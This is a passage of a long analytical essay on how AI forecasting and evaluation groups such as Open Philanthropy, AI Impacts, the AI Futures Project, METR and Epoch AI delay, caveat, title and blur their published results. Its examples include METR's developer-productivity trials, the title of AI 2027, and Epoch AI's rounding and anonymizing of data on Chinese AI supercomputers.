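Openness could also cause harm in contested areas. Opponents could use a detailed account of a policy grant to anticipate the recipient's actions, and some might harass the staff. Other people might misunderstand Open Philanthropy's thinking, which could hurt its reputation with potential employees and partners. Karnofsky gave the example of AI, where some people would see a worried funder as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others would see it as obsessed with technology and overconfident.

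The last reason was administrative. Program officers used to write one document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public. Once other staff took over the public version, the officers had more time, but each public explanation became extra work.

Open Philanthropy kept its grants database and expected to delay even basic entries only rarely. It also planned to share more information with certain people it trusted to keep it confidential. Karnofsky started avoiding the word "transparency", which he thought implied the organization would explain everything.

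Karnofsky was weighing staff time, opponents and misreadings, not the information hazards that worried Cotra's advisers, and he was writing about grants rather than forecasts. But if two outline posts took 70 hours, an official version of a report as long and uncertain as Cotra's would have been a very large project. Karnofsky had once believed that foundations have little to lose from public discussion, because they don't answer to the public, and that their silence mostly reflects a wish to avoid embarrassment. A skeptic could say that Open Philanthropy developed the habit he used to criticize, but the 70 hours are evidence against that, since he had tried openness on a hard topic and found that it brought little benefit.

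### Whose view was it?

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that disclaimers of this kind mean little. He believed that Open Philanthropy had held badly mistaken views on AI, including a median date about 30 years away, and that these views had controlled its funding and displaced better ones in public. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%, represented the organization's outlook and would affect MIRI's chances of a grant. He thought one view could direct an organization's money even if the organization tolerated dissent, so he gave little weight to the standard reply that this wasn't an official view and that people inside disagreed. He asked for evidence that shorter timelines had ever controlled substantial funding or received Open Philanthropy's public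 backing before ChatGPT's release.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had disagreed with parts of both reports, remembered them as earnest attempts to work something out and let others engage with the reasoning. He said it confused matters somewhat that the authors worked for a large funder, but that this mattered less than having the conversation at all. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's definition of transformative AI was very demanding, and that his own median for it was still around 2045.

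In the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a center Open Philanthropy funded agreed that a 30-year median reasonably summarized the organization's belief around 2020, but didn't remember any effort to promote it. The researcher recalled that an Open Philanthropy employee had once refused to disclose an opinion for fear that grantees would adopt it. Another commenter said that, as far as he could tell, most of the AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks, because the staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Karnofsky replied that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained.

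These replies answer the complaint about funding fairly well, though they come mostly from people with ties to Open Philanthropy. They are a weaker defense of the disclaimer. A sympathetic observer with some inside knowledge still attributed the 30-year figure to the organization, five years after Cotra had asked people not to. She may have encouraged this slightly by writing in her announcement that the conclusions didn't reflect the institutional view "yet", which suggests that one was coming.

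Yudkowsky also said in the discussion that he probably wouldn't have objected if the estimate had been labeled obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on. Few authors would say that about their own work, and Cotra didn't think her estimate was obviously wrong. His point is still useful, because readers take "draft" to mean that the details may change, and he objected to the whole method.

### Waiting for quality and waiting for safety

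Some people suspect a strategic motive whenever a forecast comes out late. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, which pointed to shorter timelines than Cotra's, came out on January 23, 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT. A cynic might think Open Philanthropy held it back until short timelines became respectable.

There is good evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy suppressed Davidson's report until the public mood changed. According to a commenter who did much of the engineering, Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021, then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking whether the results held up. The researcher who had defended Open Philanthropy's motives said that its large reports usually took more than a year, including a slow final stage of expert review. The researcher also argued that a dysfunctional organization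 could hardly have noticed the change in mood, reversed its policy and polished a suppressed report in two months.

The engineer also said that a nearly final version existed well before ChatGPT. Expert review could easily explain the delay between that version and the release. Delays for quality tend to leave evidence, such as earlier versions of the model, reviewers who remember reading it and numbers that changed, but a delay for safety may leave none because the people involved have agreed not to talk about it.

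In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter described an alleged case of the second kind, a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that if they said openly that timelines might be short, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. This is one anonymous recollection seven years later, so it deserves limited weight, but the reasoning closely matches what Cotra told Filan in 2021.

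Caution about information hazards may bias the public record. People who expect AI soon have the most reason to fear that their forecast will start a race, so they may keep quiet, while those who expect it later can publish with less worry. The philosopher Toby Ord disclosed a possible example in his reply to Yudkowsky. In 2017 he had asked staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center, to draw their probability curves for artificial general intelligence. Eight people's median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the date in Cotra's report. Part of the gap between Ord's 2034 and Cotra's 2050 exists because Cotra was forecasting a tenfold acceleration of the economy, which is harder to reach than artificial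 general intelligence. Even so, someone looking for a careful forecast in 2020 would have found only the later date.

The commenter who described the 2018 talk wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they can't reveal. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which lets the author prove later what they had written without disclosing it now. This would help outsiders check whether an organization had privately believed something different from what it published. It wouldn't inform anyone at the time, and a dishonest forecaster could hash ten different predicted dates and later reveal only the most accurate one.

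### AI Impacts' open drafts and late survey

AI Impacts has circulated drafts publicly so that more readers could look for mistakes. On April 1, 2021, Katja Grace shared a collection of unpublished drafts with readers of its blog and asked especially for criticism of the methods. One was her estimate of human-level performance. Another was about how much hardware people would need to create artificial general intelligence, a question close to the one that had made Cotra's advisers nervous seven months earlier.

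The organization's survey of AI researchers has been slower to appear, although the 2023 round took only about three months. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and posted *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) on January 5, 2024. The 2024 round took far longer. When Chalk (2025) asked for recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace answered on July 30 that the 2024 results should be out soon. She again described them as coming soon in a list of questions and answers about the survey's methods, which AI Impacts published on October 31, 2025, ten months after the end of 2024. That list was still the newest post on the blog in mid-April 2026, so the results, which have since been published, may have taken more than fifteen months.

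Grace wrote the list to clear up misunderstandings of earlier rounds before new numbers arrived. These had made the survey look weaker than it was, and arose partly because her team had described the 2022 methods too briefly. For example, some readers thought that few respondents had answered the questions about human extinction, but the team had randomly given different people different versions of them. This explains why the list came first, but the team didn't give it as a reason for the delay. The results may have taken longer because AI Impacts is a small organization and the paper is long. Nothing suggests that the team thought the results were dangerous.

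The delay still made the forecasts less useful. In the 2023 round, the combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that AI would reach several milestones by 2028, including building a payment processing site from scratch. When a forecast covers only a few years, waiting more than a year to publish it leaves readers much less time to use it. AI Impacts could have posted a bare table of medians early and marked it as preliminary, but journalists would have quoted those medians without the explanation Grace was trying to provide.

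### How the AI Futures Project prepared *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* grew out of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress that Kokotajlo posted unfinished in 2021. He has said that he saw the later scenario as more or less keeping a promise to complete the story. In the meantime, readers could compare the story's early years with what happened, and he thought it had held up well.

The team sought advice from people likely to disagree with it. According to Kokotajlo's comments under Yudkowsky's post, the team interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and later surveyed opinions on possible titles. Yudkowsky disliked the chosen title because it included a year, but he didn't complain before the launch because he expected that objecting would have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team probably would have changed it, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he may have made a mistake.

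This shows a weakness of early review. Yudkowsky could comment on the plan, but the title didn't exist yet, and he didn't know the authors would still listen to him later. A second round of review, using the nearly finished text, can catch such problems. For a later scenario, about a good future after advanced AI, a team member invited readers of the same thread to email him with feedback on the content or the name.

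Forecasters can also learn after publication by comparing their predictions with events. AI Futures Project says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that it recorded its forecasts for 2025 in advance and found the comparison useful. It also reports that a wider pool of forecasters' combined predictions for that year were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. The exercise tests short-range predictions of measurable things, so it provides little evidence about the later parts of *AI 2027*.

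When Yudkowsky objected that someone who can get either 2030 or 2050 out of Cotra's model is really relying on intuition, Kokotajlo agreed that intuition is central to his own forecasts. He said that working with a model refines and sometimes changes his intuitions, and that he would try to emphasize this more in future releases. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) praised the team for being about as open as possible about the limits of its approach, but thought that many people constantly misread the scenario anyway.

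### METR's rough notes

METR has a permanent *Notes* page for unpolished work. The page is headed "Rough/unpolished research updates and speculation" and directs readers elsewhere for the main research. METR posted 20 notes there between August 2025 and November 2026, most under the names of individual staff.

The label is only a warning about quality, and unlike Cotra's announcement, the page doesn't ask anyone to limit sharing. The label lets staff publish ideas that might never justify a full paper. In July 2026, for instance, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' output. An outsider can easily check an argument like this, and it loses most of its value if it waits a year for review.

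Some notes are much more speculative than others. In February 2026, Kwa described a forecasting model with only eight parameters, based on the AI Futures Project's model. It predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. A month later, another note reported an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether AI can fix real software problems. The experiment found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. Both notes carry the same warning, although the first is a heavily simplified forecast and the second reports a measurement.

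METR also posted *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* on the page, in which Kwa responded to misinterpretations of the organization's most famous result. People who saw the original chart in a newspaper were unlikely to find the clarification among the rough notes. The 2032 forecast, by contrast, can spread too easily, because Kwa put the date in the title and people can share it on social media without the page heading that calls it speculation.

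## How do they word a result that is likely to be misread?

People share titles and graphs without the caveats. METR has described in some detail how it dealt with this for a result its own staff hadn't expected.

### Two headlines for one trial

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

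METR staff worried that people would conclude from the trial that AI tools are useless. In an essay about presenting the trial, METR describes two candidate titles for the main graph, one based on "AI Slows Down Developers" and the other on "Developers Overestimate Speedup".

The title about overestimation was statistically safer than one about the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so slightly different data could have left METR unable to rule out that AI made no difference. But even the lower end is 22 percentage points from the 20% speedup the developers thought they had experienced. METR also expected the overestimation to hold in more settings than the slowdown, which might disappear with other kinds of work or later models.

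METR led with the slowdown anyway. It trusted its measurement, and a title with "overestimate" would have hidden a real effect because it would also have fitted a small speedup. The slowdown was in some tension with METR's own time-horizon results, which METR thought made it more important to report clearly. The finding was awkward for the many METR researchers who believed that AI was already impressive and improving fast, but they didn't play it down, even though they had a respectable statistical reason to do so.

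The essay presents the choice as a dilemma. If researchers publicize only the takeaway they consider correct, readers get the researchers' views along with the data. For example, if METR's staff overestimate AI, playing down the slowdown would have passed their mistake on to everyone else. But if researchers report only the data, hurried readers have to guess what it means, and someone who knows less about the study will write the summary instead.

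METR tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full paper. The paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, doesn't state the result. METR expected people to share the graph by itself, so it put the finding on the graph, along with the developers' experience, the size of their projects and the number of tasks. The final wording mentioned both the slowdown and the mistaken forecasts.

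### What METR has found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported these raw results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

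Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because the trial was missing people and tasks that AI probably helps most. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to report how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than the raw numbers show, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

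People soon began sharing the 18% without its caveats. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned that they were treating it as if METR had found an 18% productivity boost. In its own progress report for that winter, METR wrote that the new data "suggests that more recent AI models cause material acceleration", though the next sentence called the method unreliable. Even with that caveat, METR described the result, which fitted its staff's expectations, more confidently in this report for supporters than in the research post.

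METR's other methods have produced larger estimates, which it usually presents with a warning close by. Using records of seven staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code, METR (2026) estimated that the agent cut the time they spent on the tasks it assisted by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher called this a soft upper bound, because people also use AI for tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high as without it. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged themselves.

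The newest experiment is also easy to misquote. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. That figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

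In December 2026, METR's home page still featured the 2025 slowdown paper next to the time-horizon paper, with equal prominence. The page didn't feature the follow-up, so a visitor in a hurry could mistake the slowdown for METR's current view.

### The time-horizon graph

METR's experience with the time-horizon graph had influenced how it presented the trial. Many people thought the graph described all tasks, but METR was only comfortable making claims about software tasks that a computer can score automatically. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR admitted that it should have been clearer in places such as the blog post. The paper's original 2025 title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, was also broad, and METR has since inserted the word "Software" before "Tasks". By then, some readers had already taken the result too broadly. In February 2026, Coast FM reported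 in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months.

People also read the graph too precisely. In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa cited Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% time horizon METR estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes. The confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so it makes little sense to care whether a new model scores 10% or 20% above the last one. Time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Kwa thought the paper's most important number was the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months.

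Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the human times behind the graph are too poor to support even that. METR recruited most of the people it timed through its employees' professional networks. It had about three successful attempts per task in the largest group of tasks, and it paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On some problems from METR's own software, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders it had hired. If a specialist could do a task in one hour, calling it a five-hour task makes the AI look more capable than it is. The graph's error bars don't account for errors in the human times, because METR calculated them with those times held fixed.

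The usual reply is that inflated human times wouldn't change the trend. If every task really takes a fifth as long as METR measured, every point on the graph moves down by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answered that the inflation is probably uneven, since expertise may save little time on a one-minute task and a lot on a five-hour one. He is right that uneven inflation would flatten the trend, but only a large error would flatten it much. If METR's one-minute tasks are accurate but its 256-minute tasks should count as 64 minutes, the range covers six doublings instead of eight, and the doubling time rises from seven months to a little over nine.

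Witkin's criticism therefore weakens statements about what a particular model can do more than it weakens the claim of rapid growth. Kwa acknowledged a related problem: most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Witkin also thought METR could have led with a different graph, in which no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier, more realistic half of the tasks. That graph would have been equally accurate, though far fewer people would have shared it.

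METR faced a similar choice in November 2026, when it added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Its headline mentioned the models' poor judgment. Kinniment and colleagues' title doesn't, though it mentions rapid improvement and the difficulty of measuring it. METR's treatment of the developer trial is good evidence that it will publicize an awkward result, but it doesn't always put such results in its titles.

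Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the organization's own work. The one-line summary reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of model abilities.

### The year in the title *AI 2027*

By the time the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027* in April 2025, the median forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo, for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2027 to 2028. He thought it as likely as not to arrive by that date. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum put co-author Eli Lifland's median at 2031, and the author who replied didn't dispute it.

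Kokotajlo later recalled that his median had been 2027 when the team started writing. More modeling and new evidence moved it to 2028 during the months of drafting, but changing a nearly finished story would have taken a lot of work. By then, 2027 was his mode, the single most likely year. The median can be later than the mode because AI could arrive much later than expected but only a little earlier.

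*AI 2027* disclosed this in the first footnote on its website, and Kokotajlo mentioned it in a short LessWrong post and on Twitter. Co-author Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". All of these were less visible than the title, and the subtitle shows that the correction was short enough to fit on the cover.

The critic on the forum found it a bit disingenuous to pick the most likely year and would have chosen 2029 or 2030. The author replied that a scenario can use any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecast, so long as the authors are open about it, and that *AI 2027* was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view. Another reader predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight, because a story built from likely events leaves out unlikely delays, some of which always happen. He wished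 the authors had warned of this more visibly than in a footnote, and Lifland conceded that the reader might have a point. Yudkowsky thought the authors had chosen a title that gave up credibility they would need when 2027 came.

Some of the argument was about what "most likely" means. One commenter had understood that the authors built the story by repeatedly asking what would most likely happen next. He pointed out that this gives a date earlier than the most likely one. For example, suppose AI has to pass three milestones, and each takes 6 months with a probability of 50%, 12 months with 30% and 24 months with 20%. A story that uses the most likely time for each milestone is plausible at every step but ends after 18 months, while the most likely total is 24 months and the median is 36.

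The title is still honest, because a scenario has to happen in some year and the authors thought 2027 was a likely one. But people who read only the title will take 2027 as a forecast, and it was earlier than the authors' median estimates.

### How the AI Futures Project announced its changes of mind

The difference between a mode and a median caused confusion again when the team released a new forecasting model on December 31, 2025. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity." The team complained in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this and several other articles contained substantial errors. The newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was, and had attributed the new website's default forecast to Kokotajlo,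 although it used Lifland's assumptions. The team admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the default to Kokotajlo's numbers.

AI Futures Project has treated later and earlier forecasts differently in the headlines of its updates. *AI Futures Model: Dec 2025 Update* moved the forecast later, but in the subtitle AI Futures Project announced a significantly improved model without mentioning the later dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028, with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) opened with the statement that their dates had hardly changed.

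On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The title continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and had warned that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. One of the team's own simple extrapolations still gave mid-2028. The team warns at the start of the post that they hurried and may have made mistakes, but the title expresses doubt only through the words "Looks Like".

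The November change was large and, if correct, urgent, which is a fair reason for a loud headline. The team also publishes unwelcome results openly. Near the top of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in bold that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The posts are fairly balanced, but people who see only the titles would think the 2027 date was right after all and wouldn't learn that the team had moved away from it.

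### One survey, two dates

AI Impacts has a harder problem, because the AI researchers it surveys give very different answers to two questions that look like the same question. In the 2023 round, Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same about every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116.

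An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it is 69 years later. The team assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. People asked about "every task" may think of technical problems, while people asked about "every occupation" may think of nurses and judges. The researchers wrote that they didn't know the reason.

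The abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* starts with milestones that AI might reach by 2028. It then gives 2047 as the year by which unaided machines have an estimated 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. A sentence beginning with "However" gives 2116 for a 50% chance that all human occupations could be fully automated, compared with 2164 a year before. The earlier date comes first, as a skeptic would expect from AI Impacts, which ran the survey and studies the risks of advanced AI, but the later one appears two sentences afterward.

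AI Impacts says it keeps asking each question in several ways because earlier rounds showed how much the wording matters, and that it highlights this effect when it reports results. The answers about extinction varied much less with the wording. In 2023, the median chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% in three versions of the question and 10% in the fourth. When Grace summarizes these answers in one line, she uses "at least 5%" rather than the more striking 10%.

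## How are sensitive figures blurred before release?

An organization can blur a sensitive figure by coarsening or aggregating it, so that it is too vague for some purposes but still useful for others. Coarsening makes a figure less precise, for example by rounding it, giving a range or leaving out a name. Aggregation replaces individual entries with a total, an average or a trend. Both are usually the publisher's own choice, unlike a redaction that an AI company requests.

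The clearest case is Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, which are large clusters of specialized chips for training and running AI models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes about 500 systems that came online between 2019 and 2025. The dataset gives names and detailed figures for American systems but not for Chinese ones.

### What Epoch AI did with the Chinese systems

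In July 2025, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) included a disclaimer in *AI Supercomputers* that the Chinese systems were anonymized and their specifications rounded. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), which uses a later name for the dataset, gives the exact rule. Staff concealed the names and rounded every numerical field to one significant figure. According to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, they also removed the links to sources and store the full Chinese data privately.

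The stated reason for the blurring is that Epoch AI had found the Chinese systems in public sources and wanted those sources to stay online, not that chip counts are dangerous. Pilz and colleagues left their method of finding the systems out of the paper as a precaution, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been redacted or replaced with malware. Epoch AI also mentions reports that China had become less open after American think tanks drew attention to its data.

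Epoch AI gave readers less information at the time to protect its future supply of information. This motive is different from concern about danger, confidentiality, unfinished work or the risk that readers would misread the figures.

It's hard to tell how much the precaution was needed. Pilz and colleagues think Chinese owners became more secretive mainly because announcements of new supercomputers had often led to US sanctions. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. American export controls on AI chips then gave owners another reason to stay quiet, especially if they were using smuggled chips. Yet the team estimated that it had consistently captured 10% to 20% of Chinese computing power from 2020 to 2024, so the secrecy hadn't noticeably reduced its coverage. The precaution may still have been sensible, because it only helps if it's taken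 before the sources disappear.

Epoch AI says it may give some trusted researchers the full dataset on request. It doesn't say who qualifies.

### Rounding

Rounding to one significant figure removes very different amounts of information depending on the first digit:

| Published number of chips | Possible true number | True number compared with the published one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 to 14,999 | 5% lower to 50% higher |
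| 20,000 | 15,000 to 24,999 | 25% lower to 25% higher |
| 50,000 | 45,000 to 54,999 | 10% lower to 10% higher |
| 90,000 | 85,000 to 94,999 | about 6% lower to 6% higher |

A cluster of 14,999 chips appears as 10,000, so the true number can be 1.5 times the published one. With one more chip it would appear as 20,000, so one of two nearly identical clusters can look twice as large as the other.

Someone might use a cluster's size to judge how far its owner is behind the leaders. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. If a published figure is wrong by a factor of e, and the trend grows by a factor of g each year, the error in months is

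12 × ln(e) / ln(g)

With e = 1.5 and g = 2.5, this comes to 5.3 months, so the owner looks about five months further behind than it is. The result depends on the trend. The number of chips in leading systems grew only 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate the same error equals about ten months. More recently, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that rate the error would equal about four months.

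Five months could matter to an official who wants to know whether export controls are working. But the dates in the dataset are rough too. For most systems, the team used the date when someone first reported that the system existed, and expected that date to be a few weeks to a few months late.

Rounding adds little to the uncertainty in published costs. The team's 90% confidence interval for hardware costs extends roughly a factor of three in either direction. A published cost of $300 million could be rounded from an estimate anywhere between $250 million and $350 million, but the confidence interval runs from about $100 million to $900 million.

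Rounding also has very little effect on a trend over many systems, because it raises some figures and lowers others. If the first digits follow the usual pattern for data covering many orders of magnitude, rounding makes the systems look about 2% too small on average, but a constant 2% error doesn't change a growth rate. Even if Epoch AI had rounded the figures for all 57 systems in the paper's main trend, a reader who refitted the trend would typically get a growth rate within about 1% of the original, such as 2.52 instead of 2.5. The paper's 90% confidence interval is much wider, from 2.4 to 2.7.

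### Removing names

Readers can't tell who owns an unnamed cluster, and without a link, people outside Epoch AI can't easily check that it exists. Readers therefore have to take more on trust with the Chinese entries than with the others.

Readers can still identify a cluster's owner from an anonymous entry. If an entry describes a cluster of about 10,000 chips of a particular type that opened in early 2024, and only one press release matches, a reader can learn the owner's name from it. Rounding the figures means more press releases will match, so anonymizing and rounding work better together than separately.

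Pilz and colleagues said they would avoid identifying information about Chinese systems throughout the paper, but they named some owners. They attributed about 8,000 chips in the dataset to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and mentioned two Tencent clusters. They also disclosed an entry for 30,000 H20s, chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, that probably belong to the AI developer DeepSeek. Anyone who finds an anonymous entry with that number and type of chip can make a good guess at its owner. However, these details don't reveal which Chinese web pages the team used, which is what it wanted to protect.

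### Giving a range

Epoch AI rounded its figures for the Chinese systems, but ranges of the right width would have hidden as much with less risk of misleading anyone. A reader who sees "10,000 to 15,000 chips" instead of "10,000 chips" can tell how imprecise the figure is. Ranges are more awkward to use in a spreadsheet, which may be why Epoch AI chose rounding.

Publishing only a range hides the exact value, but repeated updates can reveal more about it. If a cluster moves from the "10,000 to 20,000" group to the "20,000 to 50,000" group between March and June, readers can infer that it passed 20,000 chips during that time.

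Some ranges have no upper limit. Amazon's cloud business advertised clusters of "more than 4,000" Nvidia chips, and Vultr, a smaller cloud company, offered "thousands" of AMD chips. Pilz and colleagues had to guess the real numbers and explain their reasoning in a notes field. Readers have to make the same kind of guess when a funding list names only donors above a certain amount.

### Merging entries into a total

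Pilz and colleagues reported that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China 15%. Someone who sees only the 15% can't tell whether it comes from one large cluster or a hundred small ones. The difference matters because a company can train a leading model much more easily on one large cluster than on many small ones scattered around the country.

The main weakness of a total is that readers can subtract known figures from it. If a publisher reports that three unnamed sites have 47,300 chips between them, and two of the owners have announced 12,000 and 8,300, readers can work out that the third site has 27,000.

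Readers can also subtract one year's total from the next to find how much computing performance was added. The paper gives totals for the Chinese systems to three significant figures, although the dataset gives individual systems to only one. The total rose from 4.18 × 10^19 operations per second in 2023 to 1.46 × 10^20 in 2024, an increase of about half the performance of Colossus, the Memphis cluster that was the world's largest in March 2025. If a single new cluster had accounted for the increase, the totals would have revealed its size much more precisely than its rounded entry in the dataset. But the team added more Chinese systems in 2024 than in the years before, so subtraction gives only their combined size.

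A total is very hard to break down when nobody has published its parts. Chinese computing zones with several separate campuses sometimes report one figure for the whole zone, and the team listed this as an obstacle to collecting data.

### Publishing a trend without its data points

Publishing only a growth rate hides more than any of the other techniques. Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure alone doesn't identify any buyer or building.

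The reader also cannot question how the researchers calculated the trend. Pilz and colleagues started their trends in 2019, but they found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the performance trend. They thought that including earlier systems would probably lower the growth rate for the number of chips, but their older data was too patchy to do this reliably. A reader given only the figure of 1.6-fold a year would not know that the starting date probably affected it.

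A trend and one known point are enough to estimate the size of the largest cluster at other dates. The team made such an estimate by starting with the 200,000 chips in Colossus in March 2025 and multiplying by 1.6 for each year, which gave about two million chips in 2030. The calculation doesn't show who will own the chips or where they will be.

How well this technique protects anyone therefore depends on the danger. It conceals individual sites very well, but removing the data points does almost nothing to keep evidence of rapid growth from attracting investors or intensifying a race between countries, because the growth rate is itself that evidence.

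### Epoch AI's newer dataset names Chinese sites

Epoch AI has deprecated the older dataset and directs readers to a newer one on AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the newer dataset, which then covered 13 sites, all in the United States. It now covers 96 sites in several countries, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, which gives the name, owner, location and power capacity of the largest ones.

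The older dataset relied mostly on company announcements and news reports. For the newer one, staff buy satellite images and count the cooling units outside each building. From the number and size of the fans, they estimate how much power the equipment inside can use, and then how many chips that power would supply. Local permits often help with American sites, because data centers need permission to run diesel generators and the applications can show how much backup power the owner wants.

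The newer dataset treats Chinese sites much like American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* names a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and identifies its probable chip types. It puts the site's power capacity at 170 megawatts and its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It also gives dates when individual buildings seem to have started operating, citing evidence such as moving fans and parked cars. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* provides similar details for a site in Hebei province, which it puts at 169 megawatts and the equivalent of 32,000 H100s.

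Epoch AI doesn't explain why it names these sites after anonymizing the earlier ones. The 2025 announcement explains why satellite images and permits are better evidence than press reports, but the dataset had no Chinese sites then. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says staff accept smaller sites outside the United States to make coverage more balanced, but gives no reason for naming the Chinese ones.

The most likely reason is that Huawei can't delete a picture from a satellite company's archive, so Epoch AI has less to protect. But that doesn't explain why the Horinger page quotes a local government announcement, which staff used to help estimate when one building would open. The government could take that announcement down, and the older policy was meant to keep this kind of source online.

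Epoch AI has also publicized the Huawei site. The subtitle of *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives the site's computing power as about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. In 2025, Epoch AI feared that American reports about China's computing power could make Chinese owners more secretive. If such reports do have that effect, this one easily could. Epoch AI may have decided that the public benefit is worth the risk, or that the risk is smaller than it had thought. It could clarify this with one sentence on the methodology page.

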